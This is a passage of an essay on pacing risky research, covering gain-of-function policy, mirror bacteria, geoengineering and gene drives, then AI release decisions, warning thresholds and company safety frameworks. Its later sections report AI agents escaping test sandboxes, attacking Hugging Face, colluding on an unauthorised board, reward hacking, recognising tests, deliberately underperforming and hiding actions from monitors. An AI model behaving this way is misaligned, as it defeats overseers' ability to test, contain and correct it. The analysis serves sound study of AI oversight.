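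Under the new policy that the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July 2026, its agencies may no longer fund dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere. A project counts as dangerous if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, such as making an organism easier to spread or harder to treat, and if the consequences for society could be serious. A project that merely could produce such an outcome is "potential" gain-of-function research. An independent body reviews it, and an agency may fund it only if that body is satisfied that it doesn't belong in the dangerous category.

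Whether an experiment crosses the line therefore depends on a forecast of what it will produce. Because experts can be wrong, the policy requires researchers who find that their project may have crossed the line to stop at once and report it within 24 hours. By then, the more dangerous organism may already be in the laboratory. Under the 1976 guidelines, a biologist could usually tell an experiment's class from its ingredients. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* explains that the new policy no longer relies mainly on lists of organisms and experiments. This change covers dangers that nobody thought to list, but makes it harder to tell which experiments cross the line.

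Scientists disagree about whether the line is in the right place. ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, supports strong oversight but says the broad categories could impede work on infectious disease. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP he would rather spend money on safer facilities and training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Even some people who wanted tighter rules fear the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

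The policy permits purely computational work, even if researchers use it to design new organisms, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor work that combines AI with biology. Permitting computational work is close to the "fast research" half of pacing, since a computer file cannot infect anyone. But Joy's objection applies directly, because a file is much easier to copy than a virus, and the policy controls only what federally funded laboratories do with the file afterwards.

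The 2025 suspension is still in force in late 2026 and will remain so until agencies have issued guidance, which is due by mid-January 2027, and set up the new reviews. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, and the government acknowledges that a complete ban would need new legislation. The government can stop much research by withdrawing money, as NIH could in 1976, but it has no such power over a private company or a foreign laboratory.

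### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth uses only one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and some may be useful as drugs because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be an entire living cell built from these opposite forms.

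In December 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless strong evidence appeared that they would be safe. Their article in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argued that immune systems might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, and that most of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack it. It might then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread irreversibly through ecosystems. The scientists thought such a cell was at least ten years away, and said that engineered weaknesses of the kind used since Asilomar would not be reliable enough to contain it. Kate Adamala, one of the signatories, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

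Many people in the field were willing to give up making mirror cells, but they wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue. A molecule can't reproduce, so a mistake with one stays small, while a living mirror cell might multiply indefinitely. Almost all the expected medical benefits come from the molecules, which is probably the main reason so many were willing to give up the cell.

The difficulty is deciding where to stop between mirror molecules and a mirror cell. Some biologists would stop well short of a cell, for example before anyone builds a complete mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that make proteins. A mirror version could help drug developers produce mirror proteins more cheaply, but it would also remove one of the larger obstacles to a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a chemist in Hangzhou whose laboratory makes mirror enzymes, has argued that a distant danger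 is not a reason to stop research on mirror molecules.

Both sides want to avoid the same organism, so they disagree mainly about how much warning they would get. If the steps from a ribosome to a cell are long and difficult, and only a few laboratories can attempt them, governments can monitor the work and wait to act. If the last steps might be easy, a limit that applies only to making the cell itself would come too late, because anyone could make one using published work. Some of the steps are also part of ordinary research on building cells from scratch, which has other purposes and continues anyway.

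A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 puts the creation of mirror organisms in the dangerous category, so federal agencies may not fund it. The footnote refers to organisms rather than molecules, although the words "substantial risk of achieving" might also cover a project that came close to creating one. This is the clearest case so far of a funder ruling out an irreversible step years before anyone could take it, but also the least demanding, since hardly anyone was trying to take it.

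### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, most likely by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. It would probably work quickly, since the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. The particles fall out of the air within a couple of years, so a brief trial would be physically reversible.

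The irreversible step would come gradually. Suppose that governments use particles sprayed from aircraft to offset one degree of warming for several decades while greenhouse gases accumulate. If a war or an economic collapse then stopped the flights, most of that degree might return within about ten years, roughly four times as fast as the planet is warming now. Each year of use would make stopping more dangerous, but no single flight would commit the world to continuing. Bostrom worried that superintelligence might be launched through many small steps, and this would be a physical example of the same problem.

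In *Solar geoengineering: The case for an international non-use agreement* (2022), Frank Biermann and colleagues proposed drawing the line before development. Governments would promise not to use solar geoengineering, fund its development, allow outdoor experiments or grant patents for it. General climate research could continue. Biermann and colleagues doubt that the world could ever govern the technology fairly. They also think that developing it would lead some people to favour its use, because scientists would have careers in the field and companies would have investments to protect. Politicians might also treat it as an excuse to postpone cutting emissions.

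The evidence that research leads to use is mixed. Joy's example of the atomic bomb supports the claim, since the project continued after its original purpose had gone. But the United States carried out 27 nuclear tests between 1961 and 1973 to find out whether explosions could dig harbours and release natural gas, and then abandoned the idea. Research may also affect emissions less than critics fear. Merk and colleagues reported in 2016 that Germans who had learned about particle injection bought more carbon offsets than those who had not. But that experiment involved individuals spending small sums, and governments under pressure from fossil fuel companies may behave differently.

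Supporters of research reply that a desperate government might one day use the technology, and that it would be better to have found the dangers first. In 2021 a committee of the US National Academies recommended a research programme of $100 million to $200 million over five years, with outdoor experiments only under strict conditions. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for the field in 2025, including a few small outdoor experiments. Harvard scientists planned a balloon experiment that would have released at most a couple of kilograms of material. They cancelled an equipment test in Sweden in 2021, after the Saami Council and environmental groups objected, and ended the project in 2024. The amount was physically trivial, but the objectors opposed any move from indoor research to outdoor experiments.

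That line is easy to see but has little to do with physical danger. A line based on danger would have to allow small experiments and forbid large ones, and the size allowed might then gradually increase. It would also limit what anyone could learn. Alan Robock and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2010 that small trials can't reveal how the climate would respond, because natural variation in the weather would hide the effect, and that only something close to full use would show it. In the invented example, small experiments are better for repair, such as finding particles that do less damage to the ozone layer, than for learning the most important facts.

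Governments have not adopted the non-use agreement, and the American start-up Make Sunsets has released balloons containing sulphur dioxide since 2022, selling "cooling credits" for them. Mexico announced a ban after the company launched balloons there without permission. The amounts are far too small to affect the climate, but the launches show that caution by universities is not enough to prevent outdoor releases.

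### Gene drives

A gene drive passes to nearly all of an organism's offspring, instead of about half, so it can spread even if it doesn't help the organism survive. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, a disease that kills about 600,000 people a year.

A small trial of a strong gene drive might not stay small. Let q be the share of a population's gene copies that carry the drive, and suppose that every organism with one copy passes it to all its offspring. With random mating and no disadvantage to carriers, the share in the next generation is

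q′ = 2q − q²

which means that the share without the drive is squared each time. Starting at 1%, the drive spreads as follows.

| Generation | Ordinary gene | Gene drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 1% | 8% |
| 5 | 1% | 28% |
| 7 | 1% | 72% |
| 10 | 1% | over 99.9% |

Mosquitoes can go through ten generations in less than a year in a warm climate. Real gene drives are less efficient than ideal ones, and populations can develop resistance to them, but Noble and colleagues found in 2018 that even fairly inefficient drives were likely to invade wild populations.

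The usual answer is to proceed in phases. In 2016 the US National Academies recommended moving from laboratory studies to confined field trials and then to staged releases, with a decision before each phase. Like Asilomar's plan, this one matches precautions to risk. But the first open release of a self-sustaining gene drive is an unusually large step, because researchers may be unable to return to the previous phase if they dislike the result.

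Some researchers therefore practise with mosquitoes that can't spread a gene drive. In 2019 Target Malaria, an international research group, released several thousand modified mosquitoes in a village in Burkina Faso, all sterile males without a drive, whose genes would disappear when they died. The group learned how modified mosquitoes survive and travel, and gained experience in getting consent from villagers and permission from regulators. It planned to work up to a gene drive over many years. In August 2025, after a further release without a drive, Burkina Faso's government suspended the whole project. Opponents had campaigned against the eventual gene drive as much as against the insects already in the village, so starting with harmless releases didn't protect the project from fears about the gene drive.

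Better designs might make the step less permanent. In a "daisy-chain" drive, one genetic element helps a second to spread and the second helps a third, but nothing helps the first. The first element therefore becomes rarer over time, and the others then lose their advantage. A "threshold" drive spreads only if it starts above a certain share of the population. If the threshold is 50%, a release that reaches 1% dies out. People could also remove an established drive by releasing enough ordinary insects to push it below the threshold.

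These designs change the choice more than any pause would. In the invented example, acting at once beat waiting for perfect information if people could easily undo the harm. A self-limiting drive allows something similar, because researchers can learn from a real ecosystem and still stop. Kevin Esvelt, who helped develop gene drives, has argued that conservationists should avoid standard self-sustaining drives and use local ones.

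Self-limiting drives need more insects, and probably repeated releases, to cover a region, so a self-sustaining drive would be cheaper and faster against malaria across a continent. A local trial also can't show everything an unlimited drive might do elsewhere. Rearrangements of the DNA might turn a daisy chain into a drive that sustains itself, so laboratories would have to test for this first. Still, this is the only one of the five cases where researchers could realistically redesign the dangerous step so that they can take a smaller version of it and then change their minds.

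### When a line holds

| Case | Where people drew the line | Who could cross it | Pressure to cross it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Listed types of experiment | Fairly few laboratories, many of them with NIH funding | Scientific rivalry, but no products |
| More transmissible viruses | The expected result of an experiment | Specialised laboratories in several countries | Research careers and hopes for better surveillance |
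| Mirror bacteria | A living mirror cell, or some earlier component | Nobody yet | Little beyond scientific curiosity |
| Solar geoengineering | Outdoor use, with disputes about small trials | Many governments, and companies on a small scale | Likely to grow as the planet warms |
| Gene drives | Open release of a self-sustaining drive | A few research groups | Deaths from malaria |

People have obeyed these lines most readily when outsiders could see whether someone had crossed them, without having to judge intentions or predict results. An inspector can tell whether a mosquito has left its cage more easily than whether an experiment carried a "substantial risk" of producing a worse virus. People have also obeyed more readily when few of them could cross the line and most of those few depended on the same funder. NIH could govern recombinant DNA research without a law because losing its support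 would have ended most projects.

Weak pressure to cross the line may have mattered even more. The 1974 moratorium delayed some papers by a few months, and a ban on mirror cells delays something hardly anyone wants. Governments have never held such a line for decades against people who expected to make fortunes or win wars by crossing it. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of visibility, numbers and pressure, and the easier cases tend to have all three in their favour.

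For pacing to work, researchers must be able to answer the important questions without crossing the line, as they largely could for recombinant DNA. The researchers who paused in 2012 respected their line for a year but learned little about the danger, and climate scientists may never learn the most important facts from small trials.

### AI before release

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic introduced "AI Safety Levels", which require stricter safeguards for more capable AI models and are based loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Bostrom's proposed pause also resembles containment, and in his models the danger begins only at launch.

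But a product launch may be reversible. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from customers within hours, but it cannot recall the model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, or after a thief has copied them. A system that had copied itself to computers elsewhere might be equally hard to recover. Theft and escape can both happen before launch, and may be harder to undo than the launch itself. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment.

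An unreleased AI system also differs from a virus in a freezer because its owners want to use it. Developers often use a new model inside the company first, to write software and run experiments, and it may have access to code and computers that no customer's copy would have. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, another testing organisation, warned that outsiders might know almost nothing about such use. Testing also carries risks, since a realistic test may require tools and a network. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test that was supposed to contain them.

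Bostrom's plan depends on running the real system, because he expects much of the early safety progress to come from doing so. Keeping the system switched off would be safer, but people would learn far less from it.

His schedule lets us estimate how large this sort of danger can be before a pause stops being worthwhile. Suppose a launch today has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and holding and using the system carries a separate yearly chance h of an equally bad outcome. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should continue the pause for another stretch if safety work over that time raises the chance of a good launch by more than h lowers the chance of reaching the launch safely.

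| Stretch of the pause | Launch risk at start and end | Highest yearly h at which it is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| First 0.3 years | 50% → 35% | 59% |
| Next year | 35% → 26% | 12% |
| The year after that | 26% → 25% | 1.7% |

The first few months of a pause are worthwhile even if the system is very dangerous to hold, because Bostrom assumes that researchers learn so quickly then. A longer pause makes sense only if the company can hold the system very safely. These figures depend on the guesses in his schedule, and they leave out the possibility that the company would get better at holding the system over time, which would allow a longer pause. But the short, late pause he recommends for people alive today doesn't require perfect containment, whereas a pause of many years with a working superintelligence nearly does. Supporters of restraint can fairly take this as a reason to do the long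 waiting before anyone builds the system.

Automated research makes it even harder to separate research from the dangerous step. If a company holds a model back but uses it to design and train the next one, the product is paused while the technology keeps advancing. By the time customers receive the first model, the company may be relying on one two generations newer. An unnoticed flaw might pass from each system to the next, especially if AI systems also do most of the checking. In the extreme case of recursive self-improvement, the research itself would be the dangerous step, so a rule of "fast research, slow release" would speed up the step it was meant to delay.

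There are at least four places where governments or companies could try to stop instead.

| Where to stop | What could already have gone wrong | Who would see someone cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| Before training a more capable model | Better algorithms have spread | Outsiders, in part, because large training runs need large data centres |
| Before wide use inside the company | The model has escaped during testing, or somebody has stolen it | Mostly the company's own staff |
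| Before AI systems direct AI research | The model has also misused its access to the company's computers | Mostly the staff, and only gradually |
| Before release to customers | The model has also helped to build a more dangerous successor | Everyone |

The lines that outsiders can see most easily are the first, before training, and the last, before release. Stopping at the first gives up much of the learning that makes a late pause attractive, and stopping at the last may be too late. The lines in between fit the danger better, but crossing them can look like routine work and would be less obvious than opening a cage of mosquitoes. A company might start by letting a model suggest experiments, then let it run them overnight, then stop reading every result.

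Companies can still make the intermediate steps safer. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed methods, which they called AI control, for getting useful work from a model that might be trying to cause harm. For example, a weaker but more trustworthy model checks its output, and people examine the most suspicious parts. This is the nearest equivalent to matching containment to risk, but it has no real counterpart to Asilomar's weakened bacteria. Biologists could make a bacterium unable to survive outside the laboratory without making it much less useful inside, but an AI system's usefulness and its ability to get around safeguards come largely from the same skills. The need for powerful chips partly limits where an AI system can run, but that limit weakens as models become cheaper to run.

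Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, which looks fairly favourable for keeping research apart from the dangerous step. But the pressure to take that step is much stronger than it was in 1974. Using a model internally speeds up programming and research immediately, so a company that forgoes it may fall behind before it has released anything. No funder can stop all of the companies by withholding grants. Governments could make it easier to see when a company crosses one of the middle lines. A Californian law passed in 2025 requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The companies carry out those assessments themselves, so officials learn about a crossing only if the company has recognised it.

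## Whether warning signs arrive in time and change decisions

The Californian law depends on companies recognising when their own systems have become dangerous. To do this, they need warning indicators, each with a threshold at which a stated action is due. The arrangement fails if an indicator measures the wrong thing, if the threshold is reached too late for the action to help, or if nobody acts when it is reached. The atomic bomb project, which carried on after Germany's surrender, is an example of the third failure.

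### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, companies have built factories and customers have come to depend on the product, so changing it is slow and expensive. He mentioned a British royal commission from the early days of the car, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars raised from untarred roads.

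Warning indicators are meant to provide information while changing course is still easy. Collingridge had little faith in foresight and recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct later. Self-limiting gene drives follow this advice, but nobody has an equivalent for superintelligence. An irreversible step cannot be corrected later, so the evidence has to come before the step is taken.

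### How early a threshold has to be

Suppose that AI becomes dangerous at some level of capability, and that the necessary safeguards take 12 months to build. If capability doubles every 4 months, it doubles three times during the work, so people have to start when it is at one eighth of the dangerous level. If it doubles every 7 months, they can wait until it reaches about 30%. In general,

threshold = dangerous level × 2^(−L/D)

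where L is the lead time the safeguards need and D is the doubling time. The table gives the threshold as a share of the dangerous level.

| Lead time | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 59% | 74% |
| 6 months | 25% | 35% | 55% |
| 12 months | 6% | 12.5% | 30% |
| 24 months | 0.4% | 1.6% | 9% |

The lead time includes testing and decision-making as well as engineering. If a company tests its models every three months and needs another month to interpret the results and decide what to do, a 12-month job may need 16 months' notice. With a doubling time of four months, the threshold then falls from one eighth to one sixteenth.

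These doubling times are based on work by METR, which estimates how long tasks take a skilled person and then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimate that it has recently doubled about every four months.

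Overestimating the doubling time is the more dangerous mistake. A company that expected a doubling time of 7 months would set its threshold at 30%. If the true doubling time was 4 months, AI would reach the dangerous level after about 7 months, with the safeguards still 5 months from completion. A company that made the opposite mistake would have its safeguards ready 9 months early, which wastes money but does no permanent harm.

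Task length is only a proxy for danger, and a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. It might be harmless until it acquires one missing skill, such as breaking out of a secure network, and then suddenly become very dangerous. METR's tasks also mostly involve software, so they are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone design a virus. Nobody knows what task length is dangerous. If it is a quarter of what people assume, and task length doubles every four months, the warning will come eight months late.

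*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the problem as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control. It cautions that neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the gap is useful for organising questions but can't be measured. The gap could widen harmlessly if the controls had plenty of margin, or it could already be too wide without growing. The lead-time formula has the same limitation. It shows how quickly a comfortable margin can disappear, but not where a company should put the threshold.

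### If-then commitments

The safety frameworks of AI companies rely mainly on if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated capability, the company will have stated safeguards in place before going further. People who disagree about whether or when a danger will arrive can then agree on what to do if it does. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

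Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with prompting the company to develop filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company activated these filters for the relevant models in May 2025.

The thresholds were less useful as warnings, because models came close to them without clearly crossing them. In biology, Anthropic's models passed most of the tests that the company could run quickly. Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If capability doubles every 4 months, the results of a year-long trial apply to a model one eighth as capable as the newest ones.

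The policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could require very costly safeguards or even a pause. Any if-then commitment has this problem when the company itself judges whether the condition has been met.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped its pledge to pause if it couldn't keep the risks acceptably low. The old rule, which Semafor called a "binary trigger", required the company to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A footnote had always weakened the pledge by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have equivalent ones.

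The new policy also removed the earlier of two thresholds, which was for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It kept the later one, for AI that dramatically accelerates progress, which a model reaches when it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic concedes that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. The lead-time example suggests that this is essential, because a company that waits until research has doubled in speed will have less time to prepare than it planned for.

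Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why, and that the last was the most honest. This seems right, since the company probably wouldn't have kept the promise. But Anthropic replaced the pledge with non-binding goals and a risk report every three to six months, neither of which obliges anyone to stop. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8 between reports.

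### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Models with "High" capability need safeguards before release, while those with "Critical" capability also need them during development. The Decoder reports that an internal group advises management, which makes the final decision.

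In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Rodriguez (2026) paraphrases the clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well". This paraphrase leaves out the conditions, although OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them.

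OpenAI's Critical threshold came into use sooner than the company had prepared for. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. In February 2026 the company released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Six months later, on 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in an unreleased model called Astra. If the necessary safeguards had taken 12 months, the High threshold would have given only half the notice required.

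OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one assessment, the model took over a computer by having a browser open a single file. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen its safeguards, and now judged them sufficient for release. It began releasing the model on 3 September, but limited the most advanced hacking abilities to selected testers and planned to give defenders wider access later.

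The commitment worked as written, since it had never required OpenAI to withhold a model with Critical capability. But OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient only 25 days after the first announcement. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model itself, although OpenAI had further layers of protection. Rodriguez says outside testers told the company they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. An if-then commitment is weak if the company that wants to release the model also decides whether the evidence is good enough.

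### The accidents of 2026

By August, companies had already begun slowing down for another reason. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI determined on 20 July that the agents were probably its own. They had been taking a test of hacking ability and had escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, through a previously unknown software flaw. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

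The news led Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents, some dating back to April, in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error in the test environment had given it to them. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during another test, in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

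Both companies paused some of their work. Much of it was reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Pause | What stopped | What resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Work in research clusters that let frontier models run code or reach the internet; two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned training run | Work under stricter controls, one type at a time; the largest run on 28 August; some small experiments still on hold on 1 September |
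| Anthropic, after its July disclosures | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly internal ones; several weeks of reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments | The tests and most of the training by 31 August; some environments still awaiting review or better monitoring |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools | Reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October |

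Most details of the summer pauses come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it needed the time to harden its sandboxes and add real-time monitoring (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). The pauses were partial, and customers could keep using existing models throughout.

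The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws before it resumed training, so this short pause improved safety. It also showed how much the company had not fixed after its two-week pause in the summer.

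### Thresholds or accidents

OpenAI stopped its riskiest work immediately after the Hugging Face attack, well before it concluded that Astra might have Critical capability, so the Critical threshold can't have prompted its first pause. The threshold probably prolonged the slowdown, since OpenAI cited it as a separate reason for caution and applied its strictest security to Astra because of it. Press reports gave more weight to the accident. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) linked the pause to the attack, and Nolan (2026) linked Anthropic's pause to the incidents involving its own models.

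Anthropic's case is clearer because the company itself attributed its pauses to the incidents. The February version of its policy had no threshold for hacking and removed a reference to cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed as a capability under assessment. Williams and Freund thought the removal might mean that Anthropic no longer considered a catastrophe of this kind likely. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

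Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentions the cynical explanations that leading companies want to shut out competitors, cut spending before going public, or hide a shortage of computing power. Such motives are hard to rule out, but they don't explain the timing well. OpenAI stopped right after an attack, and it stopped the kinds of work that could have led to another. Its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors, which would be a strange choice for a company short of chips.

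Companies sometimes slowed down without an accident prompting them. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after staff saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model learns to get rewards without doing the task. One sign was that the model had started leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its work, even when nobody had mentioned one. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them, and it found problems in more than 10% of those it was using. That month it also began moving about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Axios reported the move together with the summer's pauses, but Anthropic says it began before the accidents.

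Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic postponed its next model in November, also as a precaution, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Warning signs did change decisions in 2026, but published thresholds didn't cover most of those signs. Staff noticed something wrong and managers let them act on it. This reflects well on the people involved, but outsiders can't predict whether it will happen again or hold a company to it.

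Accidents are the wrong signal to wait for when a step is irreversible, because the first serious one may leave no chance to correct course. But a small accident can be a good warning if people agree beforehand how they will respond. OpenAI seems to have moved in this direction. In July it paused part of its training after its agents broke into another company's systems. In September it made a broader pause over less serious behaviour, stopping nearly all work that let its most capable models use tools after a model got limited internet access.

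OpenAI's new monitoring rule is also an if-then commitment. Automated monitors examine models' actions and written reasoning. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Unlike the thresholds in the companies' frameworks, this rule has a clear trigger and a deadline.

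Timely warning still depends on the monitors detecting what happens. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

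Dario Amodei cited two warning signs when he called for a slowdown in September, the Indian Express reports. One was an accident, the Hugging Face attack, and the other was a trend, early evidence of AI systems improving themselves. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, a safeguard that takes a year to build might not be ready in time.

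### What the tests can miss

In July the danger came from the tests themselves. Companies often test a model's hacking skills with the usual safeguards switched off, to see what it can do without them. They also run such tests many thousands of times and reward persistence in getting around obstacles. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on training and internal use, which it considered riskier. Anthropic says its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations.

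Tests can also give false reassurance. According to Rodriguez, Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and a model that behaves well in a test it recognises may not do so outside it. Astra wrote much less in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works, when testers told it that someone was reading. Researchers have caught models deliberately doing badly on tests when doing well would have prevented their release.

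The Claude models may have made the opposite mistake. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation, and Anthropic suspects that they explained away evidence that they had reached the real internet. A model that confuses a simulation with the real internet can therefore be dangerous even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can't solve without breaking the rules.

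Tests also become too easy as models improve. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. A model that barely solves the hardest problem would get the same score as one that could solve much harder ones. OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it made a new test from 20 newer flaws.

METR's measure has also reached its limit. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 4 months and people need 12 months' lead time, they must act when it reaches about 21 hours. But METR said in May 2026 that its measurements were unreliable above 16 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that. People using this indicator would lose reliable measurements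 just before they were supposed to act.

Supporters of testing reply that imperfect tests can still separate very dangerous systems from the rest, as they do in Bostrom's model. This argument is most convincing for tests of ability, because a model can't fake a working attack on a well-defended browser, although it can hide a skill. Astra's successful attacks were therefore good evidence that it had reached the Critical level, even though its perfect score on ExploitBench didn't show how far beyond that level it was.

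There is also some evidence that tests of behaviour can identify extreme cases. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments that let it earn rewards by cheating, then put it through simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked other simulated systems, while several of the company's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree. But Claude models had broken into real systems only months earlier, so behaving better than the deliberately trained model isn't enough to show that a model is safe.

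When models can recognise tests, a pass is weakened as evidence more than a failure is, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Dangerous models fail 90% of the tests they don't recognise, while safe models fail 5% of tests. A dangerous model that recognises a test behaves like a safe one.

| How often a dangerous model recognises the test | Chance it is dangerous after a pass | After a failure |
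|---|---|---|
| Never | 3% | 82% |
| Half the time | 12% | 70% |
| Always | 20% | 20% |

If a model recognises tests as often as GPT-6.1 Astra does, a failure is still a strong reason to stop, but a pass leaves more than four times as much risk as it would if the model never recognised tests. Companies could use such tests to hold back bad models, as OpenAI apparently did with Astra, but require better evidence before declaring a model safe.

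OpenAI gave its models very hard or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Sol's result is a clear warning, but Astra's could mean either that OpenAI had fixed the problem or that Astra had recognised the tests.

Running more tests would help if a dangerous model recognised each one independently. In the example, a model that recognised half of them would pass ten in a row only about once in 600 attempts. But tests that one company designs probably share the features that make them recognisable, so a model that has learned to recognise one may recognise them all.

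## Whether defences can be ready first

Warning signs help only if people can do something useful with the time they gain. In the invented example, waiting was worth 7.02 even when nobody learned anything, because someone used the delay to cut the chance of harm from 5% to 2%. Differential technology development, which Bostrom named in 2002, means trying to bring protective technologies into use before dangerous ones.

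### Four kinds of technology

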